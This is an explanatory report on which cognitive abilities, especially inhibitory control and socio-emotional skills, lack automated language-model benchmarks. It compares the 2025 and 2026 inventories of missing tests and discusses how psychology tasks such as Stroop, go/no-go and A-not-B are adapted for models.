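# Cognitive abilities that language-model benchmarks do not cover

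## What it means for an ability to have no benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models. Hundreds exist, covering mathematics, programming, medical knowledge and many other subjects. Psychologists study human abilities that these benchmarks mostly leave out, such as holding back an impulse or calming oneself down. For some of these abilities, no test existed that a laboratory could run on a model and score without people reading the answers. A coverage gap is an ability on a stated list for which no usable test is available.

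In early 2025, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues looked for a test of each ability on a list of cognitive abilities and found no usable test for five of them (*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*). That finding is the basis for this report's subject, but newer tests have made it partly out of date. Several of these tests measure inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual or tempting response in favour of one that fits the goal.

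### From a question to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The score measures performance on the task, but people usually want to make a claim about the phenomenon, which requires an argument connecting the two.

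Tasks vary a good deal in how easy they are to score. SimpleToM, one of the benchmarks that Momentè and colleagues used, consists of short stories with questions about what the characters know and do. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips inside, and the model must answer yes or no to whether Mary, who is shopping, is likely to be aware of the mould. The correct answer is no, because Mary cannot see into a closed can. A program compares the model's answer with the key and gives one point or none. Random guessing gets about half of such questions right, so a score near 50% is no evidence of ability.

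*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes an open-ended item in which the model acts as a support agent and has to handle a refund for a frustrated customer. A program can check whether the refund went through, whether the agent verified the customer's identity, and whether the conversation stayed within ten turns. But the agent must also show empathy for the customer's frustration. An answer key can't determine this, because many different replies would meet the criterion and a reply full of sympathetic phrases might still fail it. The grader has to judge the reply using a rubric, a written set of criteria for a good answer.

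### Programs, people and models as graders

Automated scoring means grading by a fixed key or program, with no person judging each answer. It is fast and cheap, and it always gives the same answer the same mark. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching, and 40.7% used nothing else. But automated scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because its form differs from the key. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the key held 96.124991 and further digits. The score rose to 95% after the faults were corrected and the model was run in a less restrictive software set-up.

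Human evaluation, in which people judge each answer or conversation, handles variety better but costs far more. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts compared models' output with a human professional's on 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. With three samples per task from each model and three graders per sample, a single model needs 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time (less if a grader ranks several models' work at one sitting). A second panel might also reach different verdicts, since the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that researchers hardly agree on what counts as human judgement or how to collect it, though they often call it the gold standard for evaluating generated text.

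A model grader is a language model that judges another model's answers. It can grade free-text answers, and it is much cheaper than a panel of experts, though more expensive than an answer key. The grader that OpenAI trained for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still do not consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

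Model graders can also give different verdicts on the same answers from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models pick the better answer from the same pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the same grader's majority verdict. Yagubyan made consistency harder by choosing pairs of nearly equal quality and shuffling the order of the two answers, yet on roughly a third of the questions the verdict never changed. Averaging over repeated runs helps, but a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, which reduces the savings. Larger models have the problem too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three graders on a benchmark of chat answers gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

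Consistent grading would not be enough in any case. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three model graders with three human annotators on answers about European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other much more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The paper takes this as a sign that the models share a pattern of their own. That may be right, but the average score of three people who barely agree is a poor standard, and even an ideal grader would correlate only moderately with it.

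The number of abilities without an automated test depends on what counts as automated. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, counts grading by a model as automated because no person marks the individual answers. By that definition, an ability has an automated test if a model can grade it. A narrower definition requires a fixed key or program. The guide also warns that a decision to automate pulls evaluators toward whatever a machine can readily score. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a milder version of the point. It recommends automated benchmarks where time, expertise or money is short, but adds that they cannot meet every objective. The abilities without tests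 are therefore unlikely to be a random selection. Many of them probably involve dealing with other people, where a good answer depends on the person and the situation.

### Executive functions and socio-emotional skills

Momentè and colleagues divide the abilities on their list into two families, executive functions and socio-emotional skills. Executive functions direct thought and action toward a goal. The core ones are working memory (holding information in mind and manipulating it), cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or ways of thinking) and inhibitory control. Planning and reasoning are higher-order executive functions.

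*Advancing the Measurement of Executive Functioning in Pediatric Chronic Pain* gives an everyday example of inhibitory control, in which a student keeps studying for a test while phone notifications appear. The student knows what to do, but doing it is hard. In *Insights from a Career at the Border of Developmental Psychology*, the developmental neuroscientist Adele Diamond (2025) describes the same difficulty in infants. From about seven or eight months, a baby can find a hidden toy. But when an experimenter then hides the toy in a second place while the baby watches, the baby often reaches back to the first. Occasionally a baby looks straight at the correct place while reaching for the wrong one. Diamond concludes that the baby already has the understanding and memory needed to find the toy, but cannot yet suppress a reach that worked before.

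Socio-emotional skills are the abilities people need to get on with others, including recognising what others feel and think, empathy, and emotion regulation. Emotion regulation means influencing which emotions arise, when they arise, and how a person feels or shows them. *"Emotional regulation" or "affective regulation"?* takes this definition from the psychologist James Gross. People can regulate their own emotions or somebody else's.

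*Latent Structure and Profiles of Emotion Regulation* sets out five families of strategies for regulating emotion, and a dinner with relatives can illustrate all five. A guest who expects a quarrel with an uncle can decline the invitation or sit at the far end of the table. Once the uncle starts, the guest can listen to a different conversation, or decide that the uncle is lonely and means no harm. If the guest gets angry anyway, they can still keep a level voice.

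### Three meanings of "no benchmark exists"

Sometimes an ability has no benchmark because nobody has built a dataset for it. Without items or scores, any claim about how well models do rests on anecdote or on inference from tests of other abilities. Somebody has to write the test, which need not take long if psychologists already have a laboratory task that works in text.

In other cases a dataset exists but people must grade the answers. The original researchers' scores cover only the models they tested, and anyone who wants to add a newer model has to recruit new graders who are about as strict as the first ones. Researchers who run many tests on many models tend to leave such datasets out, as Momentè and colleagues did. A language model can grade the answers instead, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated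 grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Until someone does this, nobody knows how reliable the new scores are.

A dataset that a program can score without human graders may also lack evidence that its results reflect the ability in its title. Such evidence would support the dataset's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers study things, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Evidence can take several forms. The items should cover all the important aspects of the ability. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, but not with scores on tests of unrelated ones. They should also predict behaviour outside the test.

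Bean and colleagues found evidence of construct validity in only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed, even though they accepted as evidence a mere suggestion that a paper's design captured users' intentions better. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were for concepts that researchers define in competing ways or have no clear definition for.

A test of inhibitory control can look reasonable and still fail to measure it. Suppose an item asks what a student should do when the phone buzzes, and the correct option is to ignore it and keep studying. The item is easy to write and score, and most models would presumably get it right. But it measures knowledge of the right response, which by Diamond's account even the babies had. Inhibitory control is the ability to produce that response despite a stronger habit of doing something else, so a valid item has to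 trigger such a habit.

### Tests under other names

A reviewer may also report a gap where there is none, because the test goes by another name. As a graduate student, Diamond noticed that developmental psychologists and neuroscientists had been using essentially the same task since the 1930s without realising it. The subject watches someone hide a reward in one of two places, waits a few seconds and then reaches for it. Developmental psychologists gave the task to infants and called it "A-not-B", while neuroscientists gave it to monkeys and called it "delayed response". The versions differ only in when the reward moves. In A-not-B it stays in one place until the subject has been right twice in a row, and in delayed response the place varies at random. Anyone who searched for only one of the names would have missed decades of results published under the other.

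Reviews of benchmarks run a similar risk, because they find papers by keyword. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 conference papers and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". That step excludes a paper that adapts a psychologist's task and calls it an experiment rather than a benchmark. Likewise, a search for "inhibitory control" can miss a dataset described as a test of distraction. Either search can lead a reviewer to report that no test exists when one does.

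### A gap depends on the list

Even a perfect search for benchmarks has to start from a list of abilities, and psychologists have not agreed on one. *Attentional and executive functions in children and adolescents with developmental coordination disorder* notes that it is still unclear how many components executive functions have and how to group them. Besides the three core abilities, the candidates include goal-setting, organisation, self-regulation and fluency. An evaluator who adds one of these to the list may create a new gap without any change in the models or the tests.

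Whether an ability lacks a benchmark also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. Diamond's model splits inhibitory control into interference control (shutting out distracting information and thoughts) and response inhibition (holding back an action). Suppose someone builds a sound test of whether models can ignore misleading information in a prompt. If the list has a single entry for inhibitory control, that entry now has a benchmark, but if the two parts have separate entries, response inhibition still has none. If all executive functions share one entry, it had a benchmark before the new test was built, because tests of working memory already existed.

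## Two inventories of missing tests, from 2025 and 2026

Momentè and colleagues found the five gaps while studying which mental abilities language models draw on in two common kinds of evaluation, question benchmarks and dialogue games, which required a separate test of each ability. About a year later, researchers at Google DeepMind made their own inventory as part of a plan for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). They started from a different list of abilities and named different gaps.

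### Sixteen abilities, eleven of them with tests

The 2025 list covers seven executive functions and nine socio-emotional skills that people need to use language for a purpose, rather than to form grammatical sentences. For each one, Momentè and colleagues looked for an existing dataset that tests it in isolation, and they discarded any dataset that needed human grading. They give no reason for this rule, but speed would have been a good one. On a single graphics processor, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) finished eight of the ten chosen datasets in under seven minutes each.

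The table shows what they chose, with the lowest and highest scores among the nine models they ran.

| Ability | What the model has to do | Scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive functions** | | |
| Working memory | Say whether each letter in a series matches the one three places back | 21–85 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Follow rules that change, in two tests from neuropsychology | 15–44 |
| Inhibitory control | *No dataset found* | |
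| Logical reasoning | Answer multiple-choice questions on deduction (LogiQA 2.0) | 32–56 |
| Causal reasoning | Answer yes/no questions on cause and effect (CLadder) | 50–59 |
| Commonsense reasoning | Choose between two answers to a short puzzle (WinoGrande) | 51–60 |
| Planning | Plan trips and schedule meetings under constraints (Natural Plan) | 5–34 |
| **Socio-emotional skills** | | |
| Pragmatics | Interpret irony, metaphor, indirect requests and the like | 51–85 |
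| Theory of mind | Say what a character in a story knows (SimpleToM) | 47–95 |
| Attribution and judgement | Predict what the character will do, or judge whether it was reasonable (SimpleToM) | 26–58 |
| Social commonsense | Answer questions about motives and reactions (Social IQa) | 45–57 |
| Emotional intelligence | Rate a character's emotions in a dialogue (EQ-Bench) | 55–83 |
| Emotion regulation | *Human graders needed* | |
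| Self-awareness | *Human graders needed* | |
| Empathy | *Human graders needed* | |
| Social problem-solving | *Human graders needed* | |

In a footnote, Momentè and colleagues report that they found no dataset for inhibitory control. They did find datasets for emotion regulation, self-awareness, empathy and social problem-solving, but excluded them only because they all required human evaluation. Their table therefore lists no test for these four of the nine socio-emotional skills, even though the main text says that small benchmarks already exist for almost all nine.

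Emotion regulation is less clear than the other three. The footnote has a citation directly after each of self-awareness, empathy and social problem-solving, but not after emotion regulation. Perhaps the self-awareness dataset, which comes from models playing a game, was meant to cover emotion regulation too. The paper also lists no search terms, so it could have missed a test of inhibitory control that went by another name. All five places were still empty in the September 2025 version.

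### What the filled places measure

A filled place in the table means that there is one dataset that a program can score, and that dataset may cover only part of the ability. Momentè and colleagues define emotional intelligence as recognising, interpreting and managing one's own and other people's emotions. In EQ-Bench, the test they use for it, the model reads a short, emotionally charged dialogue and rates four emotions that a character might be feeling. It never has to manage any emotions. Because the definition already includes managing emotions, the list could have left out emotion regulation as a separate entry, and the table would then have had one fewer gap.

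The working-memory scores raise another doubt, because three of the nine models scored well below chance. The model sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter three places back, so random guessing would score about 50%. OLMo-2-13B scored 34%, Falcon3-10B 33% and Phi-4-mini 21%. Forgetting the letters would reduce a model to guessing, but would not by itself push its score below 50%. Something else must have gone wrong, such as always answering "match" or not following the answer format. The test may be a poor measure of memory for these three models even if it works well for the other six.

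SimpleToM shows the benefit of listing closely related abilities separately. Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 95% of the questions about what a character knows. It scored 28% on questions about what the character will do and whether the character's behaviour was reasonable, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. It could tell that Mary was unaware of the mould in the closed can, but it mostly answered questions about behaviour and reasonableness as if the character knew. Averaging the two results under a single entry for "understanding other people" would have produced an unremarkable score and hidden the difference.

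### Nine models on question benchmarks and games

After covering eleven abilities, Momentè and colleagues turned to their original question. Their nine models had between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters, and all were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The question benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and BBH, which has hard tasks in language, mathematics and common sense. The dialogue games included Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using forbidden words, and Private/Shared, in which a customer answers a travel agent's questions and must keep track of what the agent already knows.

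The games separated models that looked alike on the question benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, scored 78% and 83% on MMLU but 90% and 48% on the game Private/Shared. But some games were too hard to be informative. Six of the nine models scored zero on a game about reconstructing a grid from instructions, and none scored above 5% on standard Wordle.

To relate the abilities to the two kinds of evaluation, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which measures how far two tests put the same models in the same order. Nine models make 36 pairs. A pair is concordant if the model that wins on one test also wins on the other, and discordant if the winner changes. With $P$ concordant pairs, $Q$ discordant pairs, and corrections $T_x$ and $T_y$ for ties on each test, the version they used is

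$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + T_x)(P + Q + T_y)}}$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Only the order matters, so a model's lead of half a point counts the same as a lead of fifty points.

Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both question benchmarks and games. Working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with games, while planning mattered more for question benchmarks. Momentè and colleagues suggest that games draw more on socio-emotional skills, but call the analysis speculative because carefully made cognitive tests for language models are still lacking.

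Their published scores show that a few models can change such a result. Between working memory and Taboo, 29 pairs are concordant and 7 discordant, which gives a tau of 0.61. Between working memory and MMLU, the counts are 26 and 10, for a tau of 0.44. With nine models and no ties, a positive correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if at most 8 pairs are discordant. A difference of three pairs therefore makes working memory significantly correlated with Taboo but not with MMLU. Seven of the ten discordant pairs for MMLU involve Phi-4-mini or Falcon3-10B, which scored below chance on working memory. Without those two models, tau is 0.71 for MMLU and 0.52 for Taboo, which reverses the finding. This example does not overturn the paper's main comparison, which combines several games, but it supports the researchers' own caution.

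The scores on the ability tests are sometimes too close to rank models reliably. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, six of the nine models scored between 51% and 54%. With 1,267 questions, a difference of a point or two can easily be luck. Larger models also tend to do better at most things, so two tests may rank models similarly even if they draw on different abilities. The researchers also had the models answer without reasoning step by step, whereas current models usually reason first.

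The missing tests also limit the analysis, as the game Taboo shows. In one round, a player had to describe "clear" without using "crystal", "obvious" or "confident". Those words come to mind when describing "clear", so playing well seems to require holding them back. Momentè and colleagues link the game to working memory, common sense, logical reasoning, pragmatics and theory of mind, but they had no test of inhibitory control, so they could not find out whether it plays a part.

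### DeepMind's ten faculties

The second inventory comes from Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They want to find out how close AI systems are to matching the full range of human cognitive abilities, so their list is much broader. It has ten faculties, each divided into narrower abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The abilities are defined by what a system can do, so a language model can have one without working like a brain.

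The researchers propose to evaluate a system in three stages. First, the system takes a broad set of tasks covering every faculty. Next, a large sample of people takes the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty and combine the results into a cognitive profile. A system might outperform 90% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning.

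Burnell and colleagues also say that each task should target a specific ability, and that the set should vary in difficulty and format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. Ideally the questions should be private, so that no model has seen them in training, and an independent party should audit both tasks and results. Few existing benchmarks meet all these conditions. For example, Momentè and colleagues ran most of their tests through a public software library, so anyone training a model could have included the questions in the training data. An ability that has a test in the 2025 table could therefore still count as a gap by DeepMind's standard.

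Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way. But if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events measures how well it searches instead. They therefore leave the decision to allow tools to be made test by test, provided that people in the comparison sample get the same tools.

Even a good task gives uncertain results, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. DeepMind later addressed this problem with Humanity's First Exam, a reliability test of 544 prompts that Kelly (2026) introduced on 24 November 2026 in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. It checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The benchmark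 helps show how much to trust a single score, but it does not supply the missing tests for the listed faculties.

Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in "areas such as" metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. One day after the date on their paper, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest for new tests in the five areas where they considered the gap largest, which were the same four plus executive functions. The lists are compatible, since "such as" leaves room for more. The one general reason Burnell and colleagues give for the shortcomings of existing benchmarks is that many of the good ones are fully public, so models may have seen the questions in training. Readers can check the 2025 table one ability at a time, but DeepMind's gaps rest on the researchers' general judgement of the field, because neither document counts the existing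 tests for each faculty.

### Where the five abilities went

Only one of the five abilities that lack a test in the 2025 table, inhibitory control, has its own entry in DeepMind's list. Burnell and colleagues define it as control over learned or habitual responses, while Momentè and colleagues also include resisting distractions. DeepMind's list puts the ability to ignore distracting perceptual information under attention, and has another entry under executive functions for resolving conflicts between competing responses. If a test asks a model to identify the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour, an evaluator could file the test under any of these three entries, and that choice would decide which gap it closes.

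DeepMind's list includes part of self-awareness under metacognition, which covers knowing one's limits and habits, judging how likely an answer is to be right, and noticing mistakes. It leaves out recognising one's own emotions, which the 2025 definition of self-awareness includes. Social problem-solving has no entry, though it overlaps with cooperation and negotiation, which the list places under social skills.

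The list of ten faculties includes neither empathy nor emotion regulation. The closest entry to empathy is theory of mind, which includes reasoning about what other people feel. Momentè and colleagues define empathy as both understanding a feeling and sharing it, and theory of mind covers only the understanding. The list has almost nothing on emotion regulation. At most, it includes expressing emotions through tone of voice, as part of producing speech. A system could therefore outperform 99% of people on all ten faculties without being tested on empathy or emotion regulation.

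Burnell and colleagues do not explain the omission. One possible reason is that they separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how it communicates and interacts with people. They call these tendencies propensities and consider them important, but leave them out of the list. Much of what users would call empathy in a chatbot could be a propensity, since a model may be able to write a kind reply but rarely do so. They describe their list as a starting point, so later versions may well add entries.

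The 2025 list, in turn, has no entry for learning or attention, two areas in which DeepMind sees large gaps. Momentè and colleagues did not look for tests of learning, so they could not have reported that one was missing. Their list was meant for language use and DeepMind's for general intelligence, so neither is a complete account of what benchmarks leave out. If an ability on the 2025 list is absent from the 2026 list, that does not mean the gap has closed.

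### Reusing, reforming and re-creating datasets

Cui, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a paper from the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, also started from a list, but they set out to give every entry a test. Their benchmark, CogProbe, divides complex reasoning into sixteen mental operations. They based the division on ACT-R, a psychological theory in which separate modules of the mind, such as memory and goal-setting, work together on a task. For each operation they followed a simple rule:

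- **Reuse** a dataset if it already tests the operation directly. They did this for six operations, including factual recall and causal reasoning.
- **Reform** a dataset if it is related but tests something slightly different. They did this for four. A collection of planning problems became a test of breaking down goals, for example, once they had extracted the intermediate steps from each problem and made these the thing to find.
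- **Re-create** a test from a psychologist's experiment if no suitable dataset exists. They did this for the remaining six.

One of the re-created tests uses a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter has a secret rule about sets of three numbers and gives an example that fits it, such as 3, 6, 9. The model proposes up to twenty more sets, learning only whether each one fits, and then states the rule. A program can score whether the rule is right and how many proposals the model needed. The rule could be "multiples of three", "rising numbers" or another that fits the example, so a model that proposes only sets it expects to fit may never find the right one.

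For word association, the researchers gave models 2,000 cue words and asked for three rounds of ten associated words each. No answer is correct, so a program links the words by similarity of meaning and measures the shape of the resulting network, for instance how quickly one can get from one concept to another. Psychologists have used the same measures on people. A task with no right answers can therefore be scored automatically if someone has worked out which properties of the answers matter.

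The remaining four re-created tests measure metacognition, using questions from the other parts of the benchmark. After answering, the model rates its confidence, judges whether its reasoning was sound, and may change its answer. Cui and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy and checked whether the revisions helped. They found notable weaknesses in metacognition across the models they tested.

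All sixteen operations in CogProbe have a test, while five of the sixteen entries on the 2025 list have none. Most of that difference comes from what the lists include. CogProbe leaves out inhibitory control, empathy and emotion regulation, so no tests were needed for them. The two papers also use similar names for different tests. Cui and colleagues put "working memory update" under metacognition and have another model grade it after the tested model has reflected on an answer. Momentè and colleagues tested working memory by having models compare letters with those three places back. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without contradiction.

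The rule would still work for the missing abilities. A researcher could re-create a laboratory task for inhibitory control in text, and reform the empathy datasets by giving them fixed answers or using a model as grader. Reforming a dataset is riskier, because the new version may no longer test the part of empathy that needed human judges.

### A contest for missing tests

DeepMind asked the public for tests to fill its gaps. The contest ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes. Burnell and Kelly set up a track for each of the five areas and offered $10,000 to each of the two best entries per track, plus four grand prizes of $25,000. Entrants could try their tests on a range of leading models through Kaggle's software.

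The executive functions track attracted quite different designs. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry that asks models to schedule work shifts and compares each schedule with the best one a computer can calculate. The scoring needs no human judge, but the task comes closer to measuring planning than inhibitory control.

Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize in the same track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two designers, describes the work. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the best strategy may change with it. In the battle games, three creatures fight three others, and the player must learn from experience which types beat which. In some versions, those relations reverse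 mid-game. Each game has four versions, with 100 scenarios per version.

The designer wanted games that were easy to learn and had one clear winning strategy, so that a loss would point to a lack of executive functions rather than confusion about the rules. Five people tried the games and found them easy, while some leading models struggled. In one farm game, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then added "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

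This looks like a failure of inhibitory control. The model made the correct assessment but continued with the old action, like the infants in Diamond's experiments who looked at the right hiding place and reached for the wrong one. A failure of cognitive flexibility or planning could also have produced the same result. In a battle game, the model Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn, then spent turns re-testing creatures it had already found to be worse. The designer attributes its defeat to a mixture of poor working memory and poor flexibility. Turn Bench can therefore fill a list's single entry for executive functions, but not a separate entry for inhibitory control.

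Cost also affected what the games measure. A game can last more than twenty turns, and models tended to write long explanations on each one. To save money, the program stops a farm game and awards a win as soon as the model switches to the right strategy after the goal has shifted. This seems reasonable, since the designer found that models that switched almost always went on to win, but it makes the farm score depend heavily on that one decision.

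The same pair also entered the metacognition track, where they addressed a problem with tests that rely on models' self-reports. A model that claims to be 80% confident may just be producing a plausible number. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* proposes having the model bet instead. Suppose a correct answer earns one dollar, a wrong answer costs three, and declining to answer costs nothing. With probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $p - 3(1-p)$ dollars on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. A model that chooses to answer has acted as if it were at least that confident, whatever confidence it reports. This inference holds only if the model understands the bet, tries to win as much as possible and is indifferent to risk.

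The designer of the winning entry, Turn Bench, acknowledges its limits. "Cognitive abilities" may be the wrong term for anything a language model has, since models and minds may produce similar behaviour in entirely different ways. The scores also may not reflect the models' best performance. Wording can change how well a model plays, so a score depends on both the ability and how well the prompt elicits it, and the designer would prefer to report results over many prompts. Turn Bench also used only five human testers, well short of the large representative sample in DeepMind's protocol for human comparison.

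The most serious doubt is whether a good score on Turn Bench predicts anything outside its games. Psychologists have studied for decades how test results relate to people's performance at work, but very little comparable research exists for language models. Turn Bench's designer thinks a good evaluation should either closely resemble the task the model will eventually do or give stable results when the prompts and context change, and says Turn Bench does neither.

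## Inhibitory control measured with laboratory tests

Psychologists have measured inhibitory control in people for decades, and researchers can test it in language models by re-creating those tasks in text, as Cui and colleagues did for other abilities. Several groups have done this for inhibitory control, one of them before Momentè and colleagues reported that no dataset existed. Many models did far worse than people. But the tasks change a good deal when a language model takes them, and some of the low scores may have little to do with inhibition.

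### The tests as people take them

In the Stroop test, which John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people see colour words in coloured type and name the colour of the type. On a congruent trial the word and the colour agree ("red" in red type), and on an incongruent trial they conflict ("red" in blue type). Most adults can't help reading the word, so on an incongruent trial they have to stop themselves from saying it.

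*The effects of binge drinking on attention in young adults* describes a typical procedure. Participants answer 84 trials on a keyboard as quickly and accurately as they can. On a third of the trials they see a coloured rectangle with no word. The researchers take the average reaction time on incongruent trials answered correctly and subtract the average for congruent trials answered correctly. A larger difference means the word interfered more. They make the same comparison for the number of correct answers.

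In the flanker test (Eriksen and Eriksen, 1974), people see a row of letters and respond only to the middle one, pressing one button for X or C and another for B or V. The row "X X C X X" is congruent because every letter calls for the same button. The row "B B C B B" is incongruent because the outer letters (the flankers) call for the wrong button. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically answer in 300 to 500 milliseconds, take longer on incongruent rows, and still get 93–96% of those right.

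In a go/no-go test, people are asked to press a key when they see one signal (go) and do nothing when they see another (no-go). Go signals usually come more often, which makes pressing a habit. A press on a no-go trial is called a false alarm. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 521 people as its human comparison. They pressed on 21.4% of the no-go trials.

In the stop-signal test, people try to cancel a response they have already begun. An arrow appears, and they press the matching key as fast as they can. On a minority of trials, a tone sounds a moment after the arrow to signal that they must not press. Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed in 1984 that a go process, which starts with the arrow, then races a stop process, which starts with the tone, and that the person presses the key if the go process finishes first. A later tone gives the go process a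 longer head start, so people stop less often.

Researchers can't directly observe how long a successful stop takes, but they can estimate it with the race model. If a person usually presses 500 milliseconds after the arrow, and manages to stop half the time when the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow, the two processes must be finishing at about the same moment. The stop process started 250 milliseconds later, so it took about 250 milliseconds. Psychologists call this estimate the stop-signal reaction time, and a shorter one means better inhibition.

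### What a text version keeps and loses

A text version of an inhibitory control test can keep the contrast between congruent and incongruent trials, but it usually has no deadline, and the deadline is much of the difficulty for people. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, compare their results with experiments that force people to answer at a set moment. In the first 200 milliseconds, people can only guess. Over the next 200, they make many errors on incongruent trials, and after about 400 milliseconds they resolve most of the conflict. People who take their time therefore make few errors, which is why psychologists rely on reaction times. A model's response time can't be used the same way because it depends mainly on the hardware and on how much text the model writes.

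Some researchers measure the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. If that probability is lower on incongruent trials, the distraction affected the model even when it answered correctly. De Langis and colleagues used this measure alongside accuracy. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a similar measure on 13 models that accept images, scoring each by the probability it gives to the second of two ink colours.

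The text version of the Stroop test also has no coloured ink. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) used items in which a sentence states that the word "RED" is printed in red ink, or in ink of another colour, and the model chooses the ink colour from two options. The model receives both colours as words, and the sentence says which one is the ink. People find the test hard because they have practised reading far more than naming colours, but a model reads both parts of the sentence in the same way and may not have the habit that interferes in people.

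Kean and Boix-Adsera's other test of interference has a similar weakness. The model sees three digits and reports the one that differs from the other two. In the version for people, the digits correspond to buttons in a row. For "2 1 1", the correct button is the second, but people are tempted to press the first because the odd digit is in first place. The text version removes this conflict by asking for a choice between options A and B. Both models they tested, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, got every item right, but without the conflict, this is little evidence of inhibition.

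In *CogBattery*, the go/no-go task becomes a choice between two responses. The model must write "PRESS" for one colour word and "WITHHOLD" for the others, whereas a person withholds by doing nothing. The model's recent trials stay in its context, so a run of "PRESS" answers could still create a tendency to repeat the word.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

The stop-signal test has no direct text form. The race model requires two processes that run at the same time and finish at different moments. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it processes all the text it has received so far. If that text includes a stop signal, the signal is part of the input for the next token and does not have to catch up with a movement already under way. The program that runs the model can also cut it off at any point, but in that case the program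 stops the output, not the model.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes perhaps the closest experiment. The researchers let open-weight models reason about a problem, cut the reasoning off partway and made the models give a final answer. They placed the cuts at fractions of each model's full reasoning because its length varied so much between models and problems. Accuracy was generally higher when the cut came later. After an early cut, the models often continued reasoning inside what should have been the final answer.

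This resembles a person who presses the key after the tone. But if the model has not yet solved the problem, further steps can help it produce the answer demanded. The experiment also provides no equivalent of a stop-signal reaction time. A researcher could count the tokens a model writes after the interruption, but the count would partly reflect how much of the problem remained. Outsiders can't run the test on most leading models because the companies' interfaces don't let them interrupt the reasoning. Agents that continue a task they should abandon, as in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), show a different kind of failure to stop, because they make the decision between steps and have no deadline.

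### A-not-B errors in multiple-choice questions

The A-not-B task is easier to adapt because it needs neither a deadline nor a movement. In *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) turned Diamond's test for infants into a series of questions with two options. The model first saw several solved examples in which the answer was always A, just as the infant repeatedly finds the toy in place A. It then had to answer a new question whose correct answer was B. For comparison, the researchers also ran the questions with ordinary examples.

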